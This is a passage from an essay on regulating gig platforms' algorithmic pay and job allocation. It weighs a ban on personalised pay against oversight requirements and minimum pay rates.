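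The inspector would have to run the same test on how the software distributes jobs. Otherwise a platform could pay everyone equally for each trip and send the worst trips to the people least likely to refuse them. The ban also wouldn't raise pay if the platform offered everyone the same low amount, so it works best alongside a minimum pay rate.

People who favour a ban may object to all of these oversight requirements. Green's warning that human checks can make a bad system look acceptable applies to better checks too, since a platform could advertise its 60% detection rate and keep a pay system that should not exist. This objection is fairly weak for removals, because platforms have to exclude some people and the practical choice is between better and worse ways of deciding. It is stronger for pay, because a platform can price trips without personal histories, as Uber did for years. Supporters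 of oversight therefore have to show that personalised pay brings workers some benefit that a common rate with higher fees at busy times would not, and the evidence so far doesn't show one.
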